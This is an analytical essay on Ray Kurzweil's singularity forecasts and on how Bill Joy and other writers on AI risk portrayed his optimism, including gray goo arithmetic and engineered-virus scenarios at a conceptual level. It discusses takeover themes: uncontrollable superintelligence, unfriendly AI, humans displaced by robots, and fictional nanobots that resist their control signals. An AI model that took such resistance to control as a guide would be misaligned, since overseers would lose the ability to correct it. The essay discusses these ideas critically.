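# Ray Kurzweil's optimism about the singularity and how writers on AI risk have used it

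## Kurzweil's forecasts and how to judge a fair reading of them

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor and author who has forecast since the 1980s that machines will overtake human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. He expects the result to be good for people. His books *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought that forecast to a wide audience. Many writers who have since warned about artificial intelligence (AI) borrowed his trend lines and presented him as the optimist they had to answer. To judge whether they treated him fairly, a reader needs to know what he forecast and how sure he was of each part.

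Kurzweil came to forecasting through inventing. In 1974 he founded a company that developed software for recognizing printed text in any normal font, and in 1976 he presented a machine that read such text aloud for blind people. His later companies made music synthesizers and early speech-recognition software. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalled concluding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, even when the engineers can get them to work. He therefore began to model how fast processors, memory and communications were improving. Google hired him in December 2012 to work on machine learning and language. Penguin, a publisher of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gives his title at Google as "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary". Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) collected six people's views on AI, including his.

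### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's forecasts rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he set out in a 2001 essay of the same name. Each stage of progress yields more capable methods, which people use to create the next stage sooner. Progress therefore grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period rather than adding a constant amount. As a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, it also attracts more money and effort, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, but engineers then switch to another and the growth continues.

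Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted computing speed per $1,000 for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001, through five successive kinds of hardware.

Kurzweil uses a lake to show why people tend to underrate exponential growth. Lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1 percent of the water, so the owner goes on vacation. A few weeks later, the pads cover the whole lake. Seven doublings multiply the area by 128, so a lake that is 1/128 covered, about 0.8 percent, is seven doublings from full.

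He reasons in the same way about technology as a whole, which he believes doubles its pace every decade. When a Nobel laureate said in a debate that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil accepted that they needed a hundred years of work at today's pace, but replied that this work would take 25 calendar years. His figure is correct if each decade runs at twice the pace of the one before: ten years at double today's pace, ten at four times and five at eight times give 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. This count is slightly generous because it credits each decade from its first day with a pace reached only at its end. If the pace rises smoothly, the same work takes about thirty years.

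Kurzweil's unit, the "year of progress", is less reliable than his arithmetic. Engineers can measure the price of computation, but a year of progress depends on which events someone thinks important. Kurzweil responded by combining fifteen lists of milestones by different authors, which showed the same acceleration. But Theodore Modis, a physicist whose analysis of those lists he used, has argued that real growth processes follow an S-curve, exponential at first and then flat. Kurzweil accepts this for each individual method but relies on a new one taking over. That has held so far for computing, but it is a weaker basis for a claim about all technology.

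### Two dates and a merger

Kurzweil derives two main dates from the trend. One is around 2029, when he expects a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. He expected the necessary hardware and software to arrive in stages, with supercomputers having the capacity to emulate a human brain by 2010, personal computers having that capacity by about 2020, and effective software models of human intelligence following by the mid-2020s.

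Kurzweil also expects strong AI, meaning AI at or above the human level across the full range of abilities, around 2029. In one place he defines it more narrowly, as AI that exceeds human intelligence. He sees little distance between matching human intelligence and exceeding it, because a machine that matched people in subtlety would also have exact memory, higher speed and the ability to copy its knowledge directly to other machines.

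Kurzweil expects three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), to bring on the singularity. The "R" refers to strong AI. He thinks the word "robotics" misplaces the emphasis, since a sufficiently intelligent system would find its own means of acting on the physical world.

The singularity itself comes later. Kurzweil means by it a future period in which technological change is so fast, and its effects so deep, that human life is irreversibly transformed. He chose the year by arithmetic:

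- He puts the capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is 10¹⁶ for each brain times roughly 10¹⁰ people.
- By the mid-2040s, he projects, $1,000 will buy that much computing power.
- The world will then be spending about $1 trillion a year on computation, a billion times $1,000, so the machines added in a single year will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

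He therefore set the date at 2045. Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, so the figure has to grow a billionfold, or double thirty times, in fifteen years at most. At one doubling a year, that growth would take thirty years, until the 2060s. The 2045 date therefore assumes that the doubling time keeps shrinking, which is a stronger claim than steady exponential growth.

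Kurzweil has a reason for the sixteen years between the two dates. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Kurzweil accepts the logic but disputes the timing. He argues that a machine that passes the Turing test is about as capable as an average educated adult, and that a hundred people from a shopping mall would not get far with improving human intelligence. He expects the rapid rise once machines match hundreds and then thousands of trained scientists, all working much faster than people do. He has kept to both dates. In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book, he said a machine would probably pass the Turing test before 2029 and that he was "sticking with" 2045.

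Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines. In his picture, billions of nanobots (robots about the size of a blood cell) work in the capillaries of the brain and connect its neurons to machine intelligence. The biological part of a person's mind has a fixed capacity while the machine part at least doubles every year, so the machine part eventually dominates. He considers the outcome a continuation of humanity, writing that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". Much of his optimism depends on this continuity. Someone who pictures superintelligence as a separate agent with its own goals is picturing a different future from the one he describes.

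### Confidence about dates, confidence about outcome

Kurzweil is confident about when machines will match people, and he also expects the result to be good. These beliefs have separate support, since the doubling curves bear on the dates but not on whether a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, would treat people well.

Kurzweil is close to certain about the dates. He described his first book as presenting a future "headed inevitably" toward machines far more intelligent than people. The critical essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) remarks on his "quiet confidence in his own forecasts" and takes the law of accelerating returns as a claim that the singularity is inevitable. That is a fair description. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, later tested a separate question, how well Kurzweil's earlier predictions did.

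His statements about the outcome vary more. In the opening chapter of the 2005 book he calls the singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian" and admits that he is not entirely comfortable with all its consequences. He adds that it will amplify people's power to act on their destructive inclinations, "so its full story has not yet been written". Yet a few pages later he writes that superhuman intelligences will appear to biological humans as "our devoted servants". The same sentence appears in the 2001 essay, but there Kurzweil first called this "the likely outcome" in his view, a qualification he dropped in the 2005 book.

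Kurzweil's hope rests on a general conviction that for every predicament "there is an idea that can enable us to prevail", which he traces to the adventure stories he read as a boy. His publisher, Viking, emphasized the hope, writing on the jacket that the book "maintains a radically optimistic view", though it acknowledged in the same sentence that the threats are considerable. Kurzweil's practical advice has also favored going ahead, as in his 2023 essay titled *Don't delay AI development for large language models*.

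A writer can accept Kurzweil's dates without sharing his hopes. Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, did so in 2000 when he argued for relinquishment, which means giving up a line of technology because it is too dangerous. Event organizers and editors often paired the two men as pessimist and optimist. In the 2001 essay Kurzweil rejected relinquishment but wrote that he usually ended up defending Joy on whether the technologies he feared could be built. His example was the Nobel laureate's remark, aimed at Joy's concerns, that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk, reviewed the 2005 book on his site Fourmilab. He found the singularity physically plausible but noted that Kurzweil's outlook requires faith that beings with godlike powers will have benign intentions. Someone may also share Kurzweil's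 hopes but think his dates are decades too early.

Kurzweil knew two terms that other writers used to describe what is at stake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "existential risk" for a threat that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the early term "Friendly AI" for advanced AI built so that it keeps goals that are good for humans; researchers now usually call the problem of building it alignment. Kurzweil's chapter on danger includes a section headed "A Panoply of Existential Risks" and another on protection from "unfriendly" strong AI.

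### Four questions for each author

Writers on AI risk have often used Kurzweil's view as a contrast to their own. This is not unfair in itself, since he argued publicly for a hopeful view for decades, and readers grasp a warning more easily beside the position it opposes. It becomes unfair when a writer leaves out parts of his view to sharpen the contrast, for instance by treating his certainty about 2045 as certainty that all will go well. Four questions help distinguish fair uses from unfair ones.

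1. *Does the author quote his words and dates accurately?* The commonest slip is to attach one milestone's date or definition to another. Infobae's *Raymond Kurzweil, tecnólogo estadounidense* (2026) defines his singularity as the exact moment when AI surpasses the combined capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil put rough parity with that capacity in the early 2030s and wrote that it would not yet be the singularity. Other people's definitions add to the confusion. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularized the term, tied it to the arrival of intelligence greater than human, which on Kurzweil's calendar falls nearer to 2029 than to 2045.

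2. *Does the author tell the reader that he wrote at length about danger?* The contents list that Kurzweil published for the 2005 book shows a chapter called "The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR" on pages 391 to 426. That is 36 pages, about 7 percent of the main text. An author need not summarize them, and may find them inadequate. But a reader who comes away thinking that Kurzweil never considered catastrophe has been misled. A short account can get this right: Walker's review mentions "boundless technological optimism" and, two sentences later, his candid discussion of existential risks.

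3. *Does the author report his statement that superintelligence cannot be controlled?* In the 2005 book Kurzweil contrasts nanotechnology, whose powers people can at least try to manage, with AI: "superintelligence innately cannot be controlled". Many who warn about AI hold much the same view, so leaving the sentence out makes him look more naive than he was. Silence here still counts for less than silence about a whole chapter. The sentence stands in the section on strong AI, well over a hundred pages before the chapter on danger, and a careful reader could miss it. Joy, writing five years before the book appeared, could not have quoted it.

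4. *Does the author place the disagreement where it really lies?* Kurzweil agrees with most of those who warn about AI that machines will far surpass people, that this may happen within decades and that it is dangerous. He parts from them over what happens next. He expects people to merge with the machines, and the resulting intelligence to carry human values forward and respect its biological origins. An author who argues that the merger will come too late, or that machines will not take on human values merely by growing up in human society, has met him on the disputed ground. An author who presents the dispute as one between people who see danger and a man who sees none has not.

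## The Age of Spiritual Machines and Bill Joy's essay of 2000

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) wrote that Kurzweil's 1999 book outlined a utopia and that Kurzweil "had to be understating the dangers". The book does contain warnings, some of them grim. But unlike Kurzweil's 2005 book, it has no chapter on danger. The warnings are scattered through the second half, several of them in comic dialogue.

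### Danger in the 1999 book

Kurzweil sorted his forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by year. Chapters 9 to 12 describe life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 and end with conversations between Kurzweil and Molly, an invented reader who lives through those years and tells him how things turned out. The conversations are playful in tone but contain some of his darkest material.

In the near term, Kurzweil worried most about engineered disease. In chapter 9, he names bioengineered weapons as the greatest threat to national security in 2009. In chapter 10, he predicts that in 2019 a typical graduate student will have the knowledge and equipment to make an enormously destructive disease agent. He expects better antiviral treatments to partly offset this, but calls the result "an uneasy balance".

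Molly then tells him about an attack in Oklahoma in 2013. A disturbed former student released a flu virus that he had altered to mutate faster and to multiply explosively a few hours after infection, which delayed the antidote by 48 hours. The Biowarfare Agency then found that another agent had contaminated its batches of antidote, and it had too few stations for making more, which delayed the antidote by another 48 hours. Sixteen thousand people died, and one more day's delay would have been far worse. Molly compares humanity to ten billion people standing knee-deep in flammable fluid, waiting for someone to light a match. Kurzweil answers that people seem to have installed a lot of fire extinguishers, and Molly says she hopes they work.

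In the same conversation, Molly points out that Kurzweil had left this danger out of his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the late 1980s. He replies that he did so on purpose because he "didn't want to give the wrong person any ideas", and that by 1999 the danger was already public knowledge. Readers have only his word for the motive, but if he remembered it correctly, he left the danger out because he took it seriously, and by the time he wrote the second book in 1998, he had decided to describe the peril along with the promise.

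In Chapter 7, Kurzweil explains why the danger of nanotechnology is hard to separate from its usefulness. Machines on the scale of molecules are useful only in the trillions, and nobody can afford to build trillions of them one at a time, so they must build copies of themselves. One machine becomes a trillion after forty doublings, but a fault in the instruction to stop would let the doubling continue. Kurzweil expects the machines to consist largely of carbon, so they would feed on living things. He mentions a proposed defense in which other tiny machines hunt down the runaway ones. The defending machines would have to multiply at least as fast, and he expects the battle could do a lot of damage.

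Kurzweil tries to reassure the reader by pointing out that engineers already write very reliable software for aircraft and hospital equipment, and that none of the world's tens of thousands of nuclear weapons has gone off by mistake. But he has already joked that his own software crashes once in a while, and he concedes that his reassurance is "not entirely convincing". He considers deliberate attack a bigger danger than accident. An attacker would not have to be suicidal, because he could program the machines to multiply only in an enemy's territory. Kurzweil rates self-replicating weapons as far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, whose effects are at least fairly local.

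The later chapters also describe dangers. In 2029 Molly has just attended a conference on harmful nanobots, which included a workshop on medical machines that had begun to resist their control signals. By 2099 self-replicating nanobots have caused trouble for decades, including several serious incidents. Most people now exist as software, so the security agencies worry most about software viruses, and scanning for them reportedly takes more than half the computation on the network. Molly also mentions that 90 percent of the network's capacity disappeared fifteen years earlier and that nobody ever adequately explained why.

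Kurzweil brings the dangers together in the epilogue, under the heading "Failure Modes". There he takes back his claim that any species that invents computers will inevitably merge with them, because the species may destroy itself first. He lists nuclear war, runaway nanobots, self-replicating robots that harm their creators through bad design or malice, viruses that attack software and viruses that attack genes. He thinks such disasters must already have happened on many other planets. He gives a planet at Earth's stage "a better than even chance of making it through", and adds that people have always accused him of being an optimist.

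Taken literally, those odds mean only that the risk of failure is below 50 percent, which could be 10 percent or 45. But someone who thought the danger slight would be unlikely to choose that phrase. The passage also separates Kurzweil's two kinds of confidence. He thinks the growth of computing is unstoppable unless a catastrophe ends the whole process, but he treats such a catastrophe as too likely to ignore.

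Kurzweil has much less to say about intelligent machines that turn against people. Apart from the robots in the epilogue, he mostly describes, quite calmly, machines that people have programmed to stay subordinate, even as that subordination means less and less. In 2019 machine intelligence is "designed to be outwardly subservient to apparent human control", yet people make few decisions without consulting it. By 2029 people realize they can no longer do without it. Nobody resists the machines effectively, because they never looked threatening.

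### The meeting in the hotel bar

Joy and Kurzweil met in autumn 1998 at Telecosm, George Gilder's technology conference. As Joy tells it, he was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over. Kurzweil and Searle resumed an argument from a panel they had just been on, which Joy had missed. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle objected that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious.

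In Joy's account, neither man was arguing about danger. Joy was shaken by how soon sentient robots might arrive. He had always considered them science fiction, but now an inventor he respected was making a strong case that they were a near-term possibility. Kurzweil gave him part of the forthcoming book to read, and it made Joy more uneasy.

Kurzweil's account of the essay's origin is shorter than Joy's and agrees with it. In The Register's *TechScape* (2005), he recalled that an advance copy of his 1999 book and a discussion with Joy had led to the essay. He also called the book the source of the recent attention to the downsides of new technology, which overstates its role a little. Kurzweil did persuade Joy to take intelligent robots seriously, but Joy had already spoken about the ethics of nanotechnology at a conference in 1989. Joy stopped worrying after physicists convinced him that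 nanotechnology might not work, at least not soon. He started again in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical.

In Kurzweil's pages, the passage that troubled Joy most was one that Kurzweil had not written.

### What Kaczynski wrote and how Kurzweil answered

The passage opens a section of chapter 8 headed "The New Luddite Challenge". It is a long quotation from *Industrial Society and Its Future*, the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose name appears only at the end of the quotation. Kaczynski was a mathematician whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. Two American newspapers had published the manifesto under duress in the hope of ending the bombings.

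Kaczynski asks his readers to suppose that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. Either the machines will then make all their own decisions, or people will keep control of them.

Kaczynski argues that if the machines decide for themselves, nobody can guess how they will behave, and the human race is at their mercy. He expects people to drift into dependence on the machines, without deliberately handing over power or the machines seizing it. As society becomes more complex, people leave more decisions to machines because the machines decide better. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running are too complex for any human being, and people depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.

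Kaczynski argues that if people keep control of machines, an ordinary man may control his own car or computer, but only a tiny elite will control the large systems. The elite will no longer need ordinary people's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else. A humane one might reduce the birth rate until the mass of humanity died out. A soft-hearted one might keep people healthy and occupied, and treat anyone who became dissatisfied. He writes that these people might be happy, but they would have the status of domestic animals.

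Kurzweil follows this with a history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who organized in 1812 against the machines that had put them out of work. He grants that new jobs elsewhere were little comfort to them, but argues that automation has created more and better jobs than it has destroyed. The number of Americans with jobs rose from 12 million in 1870, about a third of the civilian population, to 126 million in 1998, about two-thirds. But the new jobs require more education, he says, and at some point they will require more ability than any human has. People will then have to merge with their technology to keep pace.

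Kurzweil thinks Kaczynski makes "a compelling case" about the damage that industrialization has done. But he rejects Kaczynski's remedy, a return to nature, because there are too many people and too little nature left.

This only partly answers Kaczynski. The employment figures address a fear about jobs, but he was writing about power. The merger comes closer, since people who have become part of the machines are no longer at the mercy of something separate from themselves. But Kurzweil does not explain who would direct the change. He forecasts for 2029 much the same dependence that Kaczynski had warned of, without Kaczynski's alarm. In his 2099, the law protects people who have stayed mostly biological, but they can no longer hold a meaningful conversation with everyone else, a position that recalls the domestic animals in Kaczynski's warning.

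Kurzweil is franker in the conversation that ends the chapter. When Molly objects that quoting a murderer discredits peaceful critics of technology, he admits that the objection is legitimate. He says he was surprised how much of the manifesto he agreed with, and he quotes a second passage from it. There Kaczynski argues that nobody can get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones, because modern technology is a single system in which medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics and computer science.

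Kurzweil accepts this reasoning. He disagrees with Kaczynski's view that the bad outweighs the good, but does not consider even that view crazy. He says his own view, that the gains are worth the risk, is a belief he cannot easily demonstrate, and he grants that humanity may conceivably come to regret the path it has taken. The gain he values most is the growth of knowledge, which he describes as a spiritual quest. When Molly asks whether people are to risk the survival of the human race for that quest, he replies, "Yeah, basically." He is partly joking, but the joke shows that he was aware of the danger.

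### What Joy kept and what he dropped

Joy reprinted the long quotation in full, almost word for word, under Kurzweil's heading. He noted that readers of the book had to turn the page to discover who wrote the passage, and he too gave Kaczynski's name only after the quotation. He had already handed the book to friends and watched their reaction when they came to the name. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. One of the bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. Yet he saw some merit in the reasoning and felt that he had to confront it.

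Joy left out everything Kurzweil had written around the quotation: the history of the Luddites, the argument about jobs and skills, the rejection of a return to nature and the conversation with Molly. Readers of *Wired* therefore could not tell why an optimist like Kurzweil had printed the passage, or that he had replied to it and agreed with a good part of the manifesto. They might well have supposed that he had not noticed how bleak the passage was.

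One of the omissions also affects Joy's own argument. He proposes that humanity give up certain dangerous technologies and keep the rest, but in the second passage that Kurzweil quoted, Kaczynski denies that anyone can do this. Kurzweil agreed with Kaczynski in 1999, and in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* he likewise denied that nanotechnology is a separate field that people can simply relinquish. Joy did not answer the objection directly, although it was in the same chapter as the passage he reprinted. He does concede part of it when he writes that the new technologies do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses.

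Kurzweil had presented Kaczynski as a persuasive critic whose remedy was wrong. In *The techies' wet-dreams*, Kaczynski (2016) later put Kurzweil among the people who treat highly speculative ideas about technology as near certainties and so expect a kind of utopia within a few decades. Joy had also seen Kurzweil as a utopian.

### Joy's argument

Joy accepts the forecasts. Until 1999 he expected computer chips to reach physical limits around 2010. He then became convinced that molecular electronics would allow another thirty years of improvement, and that by 2030 people would be building machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. A million is about twenty doublings, so he was assuming one every eighteen months. Kurzweil's yearly doubling would give a factor of a billion over the same period. Joy therefore expected computing power to reach the human level around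 2030, about ten years later than Kurzweil did. The later date did not change his conclusion, because he thought this much power would be enough to realize "the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec".

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied the bleaker part of that picture. In a passage Joy quotes, Moravec describes how northern species with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years after land joined the two American continents. He thought superior robots would displace people the same way in a completely free market, because robot industries would bid up the price of energy and space until human beings could not afford to live. Taxes and laws could delay this, perhaps for a long while. Joy tends to name Moravec and Kurzweil together, so a reader can easily miss that Moravec expected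 robots to succeed human beings, while Kurzweil expected human beings to become the new machines.

Joy's main concern is self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a nanobot can copy itself. Twentieth-century nuclear, biological and chemical weapons required rare materials or large facilities, so for the most part only states could build them. Because the new technologies require mainly knowledge, an individual or a small group could use them for what Joy calls "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He adds that companies are developing these technologies for profit and have no incentive to publicize the dangers.

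Much of this was already in Kurzweil's book. The graduate student who can make a deadly virus is in chapter 10, and the two texts are even closer on nanotechnology. Joy writes that someone who releases a destructive device need not be suicidal, since he can limit it to a certain geographical area. Kurzweil makes the same point in chapter 7, with the same example, but Joy does not credit him. Joy instead cites Eric Drexler, who had worked out the idea of nanotechnology in detail, on the danger of runaway nanobots, and finds some of Drexler's safeguards naive. The essay mentions Kurzweil mainly for his predicted dates and his hopes.

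Joy first considers other remedies. If humanity spread into space, someone would have to take responsibility for the people left behind, and the dangers might follow the travelers. Drexler had proposed a shield of defensive nanobots that would act as an immune system for the living world. Joy replies that, like an immune system, it could malfunction and attack what it was meant to protect. He extends this objection to every shield against robots or engineered organisms, which he thinks would arrive too late and do at least as much harm as the threat. He does not fully support this claim. A vaccine is a defense against an engineered virus, and developing one does not obviously endanger the biosphere. In Kurzweil's story about Oklahoma, the antidote works, though it comes too late for sixteen thousand people.

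That leaves relinquishment, which Joy describes as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model is the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The United States reasoned that such weapons take great effort to invent but are easy to copy, so a country that develops them increases the threat to itself. International conventions on biological and chemical weapons followed. Joy wants comparable inspections for the new technologies, on a much larger scale, in cyberspace as well as laboratories. He also wants scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even if doing so harmed them personally.

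Joy admits that all this would mean sacrificing privacy and trade secrets and would meet strong resistance. The precedent is also weaker than his argument requires, because the United States gave up a class of weapons, while Joy is writing about fields that he says promise cures for most diseases and large profits. He considers verification difficult but solvable, yet does not explain how inspectors would tell a forbidden experiment from a permitted one in the same laboratory.

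Joy also uses Kurzweil's odds as evidence. He cites them alongside the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30 percent risk of human extinction, and calls both discouraging. This is hard to reconcile with his charge that Kurzweil understated the danger. If a "better than even" chance of survival is alarming enough to help justify giving up whole lines of research, Kurzweil was not concealing much when he published it. Joy may still have been right that the true risk is higher, but he gives no figure of his own.

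After a career spent trying to make software reliable, Joy believes that engineers overestimate their ability to design things, and he thinks the future will more than likely turn out worse than some people imagine. Kurzweil had raised the same doubt about his own products in chapter 7 of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, but he concluded that careful engineering would make an accident unlikely.

### The merger, which Joy hardly discusses

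Kurzweil's hopes depend on people merging with machines, an idea Joy discusses only briefly. He raised it with his friend Danny Hillis, a cofounder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, who answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy writes that the answer surprised him and that Hillis seemed at peace with the process, but he does not say what is wrong with the answer. In one short paragraph, he gives his own objection that people who had downloaded their minds into machines would probably not be human in any sense that we understand, so humanity might well be lost on this path.

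Joy could have found a better objection in the book, and Kurzweil raises it himself. At the end of chapter 6, his imagined reader complains that a scanned copy of her brain would not be her, because she would still be in her old one. Kurzweil concedes "a little glitch" and promises that somebody will work it out. By 2099 this reader, Molly, has moved into the machines bit by bit over a decade, and she insists that she is the same person. When Kurzweil suggests that the original Molly might have gone on living separately after the scan, she replies that people settled the matter twenty years ago, and he points out that she would naturally think so now. By Kurzweil's own account, the merger might preserve something that only believes it is the person who went in.

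The gap mainly weakens Joy's fear that robots will replace humanity, because that fear assumes robots and people will stay distinct, which Kurzweil denies. Joy's fear of an engineered plague does not need this assumption. Kurzweil even strengthens that fear in the epilogue, where he notes that a virus could derail a species before it has had time to transfer its intelligence to machines.

### Kurzweil's view of the debate

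The essay cast Kurzweil as the optimist and Joy as his opposite, and Kurzweil, who often took Joy's side on feasibility, has objected to that role. When The Register asked him in 2005 about his reputation as an optimist, he pointed to the perils in both his books and said of Joy that "we both agree on both the promise and the peril". In AFB's *An Oral History Interview with Ray Kurzweil, Part 3 of 4*, he again remarked that people consider the 1999 book optimistic although he had written about the dangers in it. He cited the two world wars as proof that technology amplifies destruction, but said that it has still done people more good than harm.

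Kurzweil also had a practical example of his agreement with Joy. The two had recently co-written an article in *The New York Times* criticizing the publication of the 1918 flu virus's genome on the web. Kurzweil says he had also withheld his concerns about bioengineering from his first book, to keep dangerous knowledge out of circulation. He opposed giving up a whole technology, but he did not think that people should publish everything they know.

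### How fairly Joy treated him

Joy quotes the book accurately. He gives the odds from the epilogue together with Kurzweil's joke about being an optimist, and he reproduces the Kaczynski passage with only trivial changes. The word "utopia" is Joy's own, and it fits the book imperfectly. Kurzweil opens the book with the story of a gambler who wins every bet, supposes that he is in heaven and learns that he is in hell. He then doubts that people have the psychological capacity for all the good things ahead. The publisher, like Joy, took the book as mainly hopeful, and promised on the jacket that in Kurzweil's hands life in the new millennium "no longer seems daunting".

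Joy tells his readers too little about Kurzweil's treatment of danger. He reports that Kurzweil gave odds and printed Kaczynski's warning, which shows that Kurzweil had thought about failure. But he leaves out that Kurzweil had written about engineered plagues, runaway nanobots and weapons that copy themselves, and had named deliberate attack as the worst of the nanotechnology risks. When Joy says that Kurzweil had to be understating the dangers, he is describing his first reaction to a partial copy, which may not have included the epilogue. He let that reaction stand in the essay, although by then he could quote the epilogue.

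Kurzweil's statement that superintelligence cannot be controlled came too late for Joy to use, but *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contained something similar. It forecast a civilization that cannot disconnect its machines and consults them on nearly every decision. This forecast would have supported Joy better than Kaczynski's manifesto did, because Kurzweil expected this future and was willing to live in it.

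Joy comes nearest to his real disagreement with Kurzweil toward the end of the essay, when he asks whether near immortality is worth a higher risk of extinction, decides that it is not, and suggests that people choose a different utopia. Kurzweil had considered almost the same question in chapter 8, in a conversation with Molly, and decided that the gains were worth the risk, though he admitted that he could not prove it. Joy's readers would have understood the disagreement better if he had printed that conversation beside Kaczynski's words.

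## Genetics and nanotechnology in The Singularity Is Near

Kurzweil dealt with danger much more systematically in 2005 than in 1999. The first epigraph in chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near* is Joy's call for relinquishment. Kurzweil then invents titles for articles he would rather not see on the Web, including ones on how to build an atomic bomb and the floor plans of leading skyscrapers. He asks whether people are in danger and replies, "The answer is clearly yes."

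### A chain of dangers and defenses

Kurzweil lists the dangers of GNR in the order he expects them to arrive. Engineered viruses come first, because ordinary college laboratories have had the means to make them since the 1980s. Then come self-replicating nanobots, and finally unfriendly AI. In the section on existential risks, which begins on page 400, he argues that each new technology will supply a defense against the previous danger and bring a greater danger of its own. He expects nanobots that destroy viruses to end the threat from engineered disease in the 2020s. But he also expects nanobots to be thousands of times stronger and faster than living things, so hostile ones will be a greater threat than any virus. He thinks strong AI will eventually be able to stop hostile nanobots, but that an unfriendly AI will be more dangerous still.

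Kurzweil worries about a virus that would spread easily, incubate for a long time and kill nearly everyone it infected. Natural viruses rarely combine these traits, and people alive today descend from the survivors of earlier epidemics, but an engineered virus could overcome that inherited protection. In the chapter, he says this has "debatably" become an existential risk. In a Q&A about the book, he drops the qualification and says that the existential threat from genetic technologies "is already here".

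Kurzweil takes some encouragement from the SARS epidemic of 2003. Researchers sequenced the virus within 31 days of the outbreak, whereas HIV had taken fifteen years, and health authorities contained SARS with both new tests and old methods such as quarantine. But most SARS patients survived, and the virus did not spread easily through the air. He points out that someone could engineer a virus that was deadlier and spread more easily.

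The chain of defenses is also an argument against stopping. If only nanobots can end the threat from engineered viruses, a society that gives up nanotechnology will live with that threat forever. Yet Kurzweil's plan for the years after 2005 relies on antiviral drugs and blood tests, which do not require nanobots. He does not discuss the possibility that such measures might work well enough for a society to stop at the first stage without leaving itself defenseless.

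This chain of defenses is weak at both ends. By Kurzweil's dates, people could engineer deadly viruses about forty years before nanobots arrived to defeat them. No fourth technology defends against strong AI, and he admits that the defenses in his program are inadequate against it.

### The gray goo calculation

In 1999 Kurzweil described runaway nanobots, which Drexler called "gray goo", and in 2005 he worked out how fast they could consume the living world.

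He puts the biomass, meaning all living matter, at about 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and a single nanobot at about 10⁶. Replacing the biomass would take 10⁴⁵ ÷ 10⁶ = 10³⁹ nanobots. The number of nanobots doubles each time they all copy themselves, so one nanobot would reach that total after about 130 doublings (2¹³⁰ ≈ 10³⁹). At 100 seconds each, the doublings would take 13,000 seconds, or roughly three and a half hours.

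The 100-second figure comes from Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher responding to concerns like Joy's. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimated that the simplest workable replicator would contain about 70 million atoms. A robot arm placing about a million atoms a second would need on the order of 100 seconds to build one.

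Kurzweil's figure for carbon is too high by a factor of more than ten thousand. He took an estimate of all the organic carbon on Earth and, as he says in an endnote, treated it all as biomass, although most of it is buried in rock. Freitas put the carbon in living things at 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, or about 5.5 × 10⁴⁰ atoms. The error hardly affects the result, because fewer than fourteen doublings make up a factor of ten thousand. With Freitas's figures for both the biomass and the nanobot, the number of doublings falls from 130 to about 110, and the time from three and a half hours to three.

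Kurzweil then explains that the real process would be slower, because the nanobots would soon use up the carbon around them and have to move on, and such small machines travel slowly. He expects the destruction to take weeks to circle the globe. Freitas reached a similar figure of about a month for nanobots that spread from a single point at the speed of the wind. They would need only about 40 minutes if they started from a million evenly spaced points.

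Kurzweil's second scenario removes the delay by having the nanobots spread before they multiply in large numbers. In the first phase, they spread around the world for several weeks but use only one carbon atom in every 10¹⁵. A person contains about 16 kilograms of carbon, and so would carry some 800,000 nanobots with a total weight of about 16 trillionths of a gram. In the second phase, all the nanobots multiply where they are, increasing by a factor of 10¹⁵ in about 50 doublings, or some 90 minutes. Kurzweil treated this as the graver danger in *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril* (2006). He reasoned that people would see ordinary gray goo coming and could deal with it, but that the stealthy version was "the real nightmare scenario".

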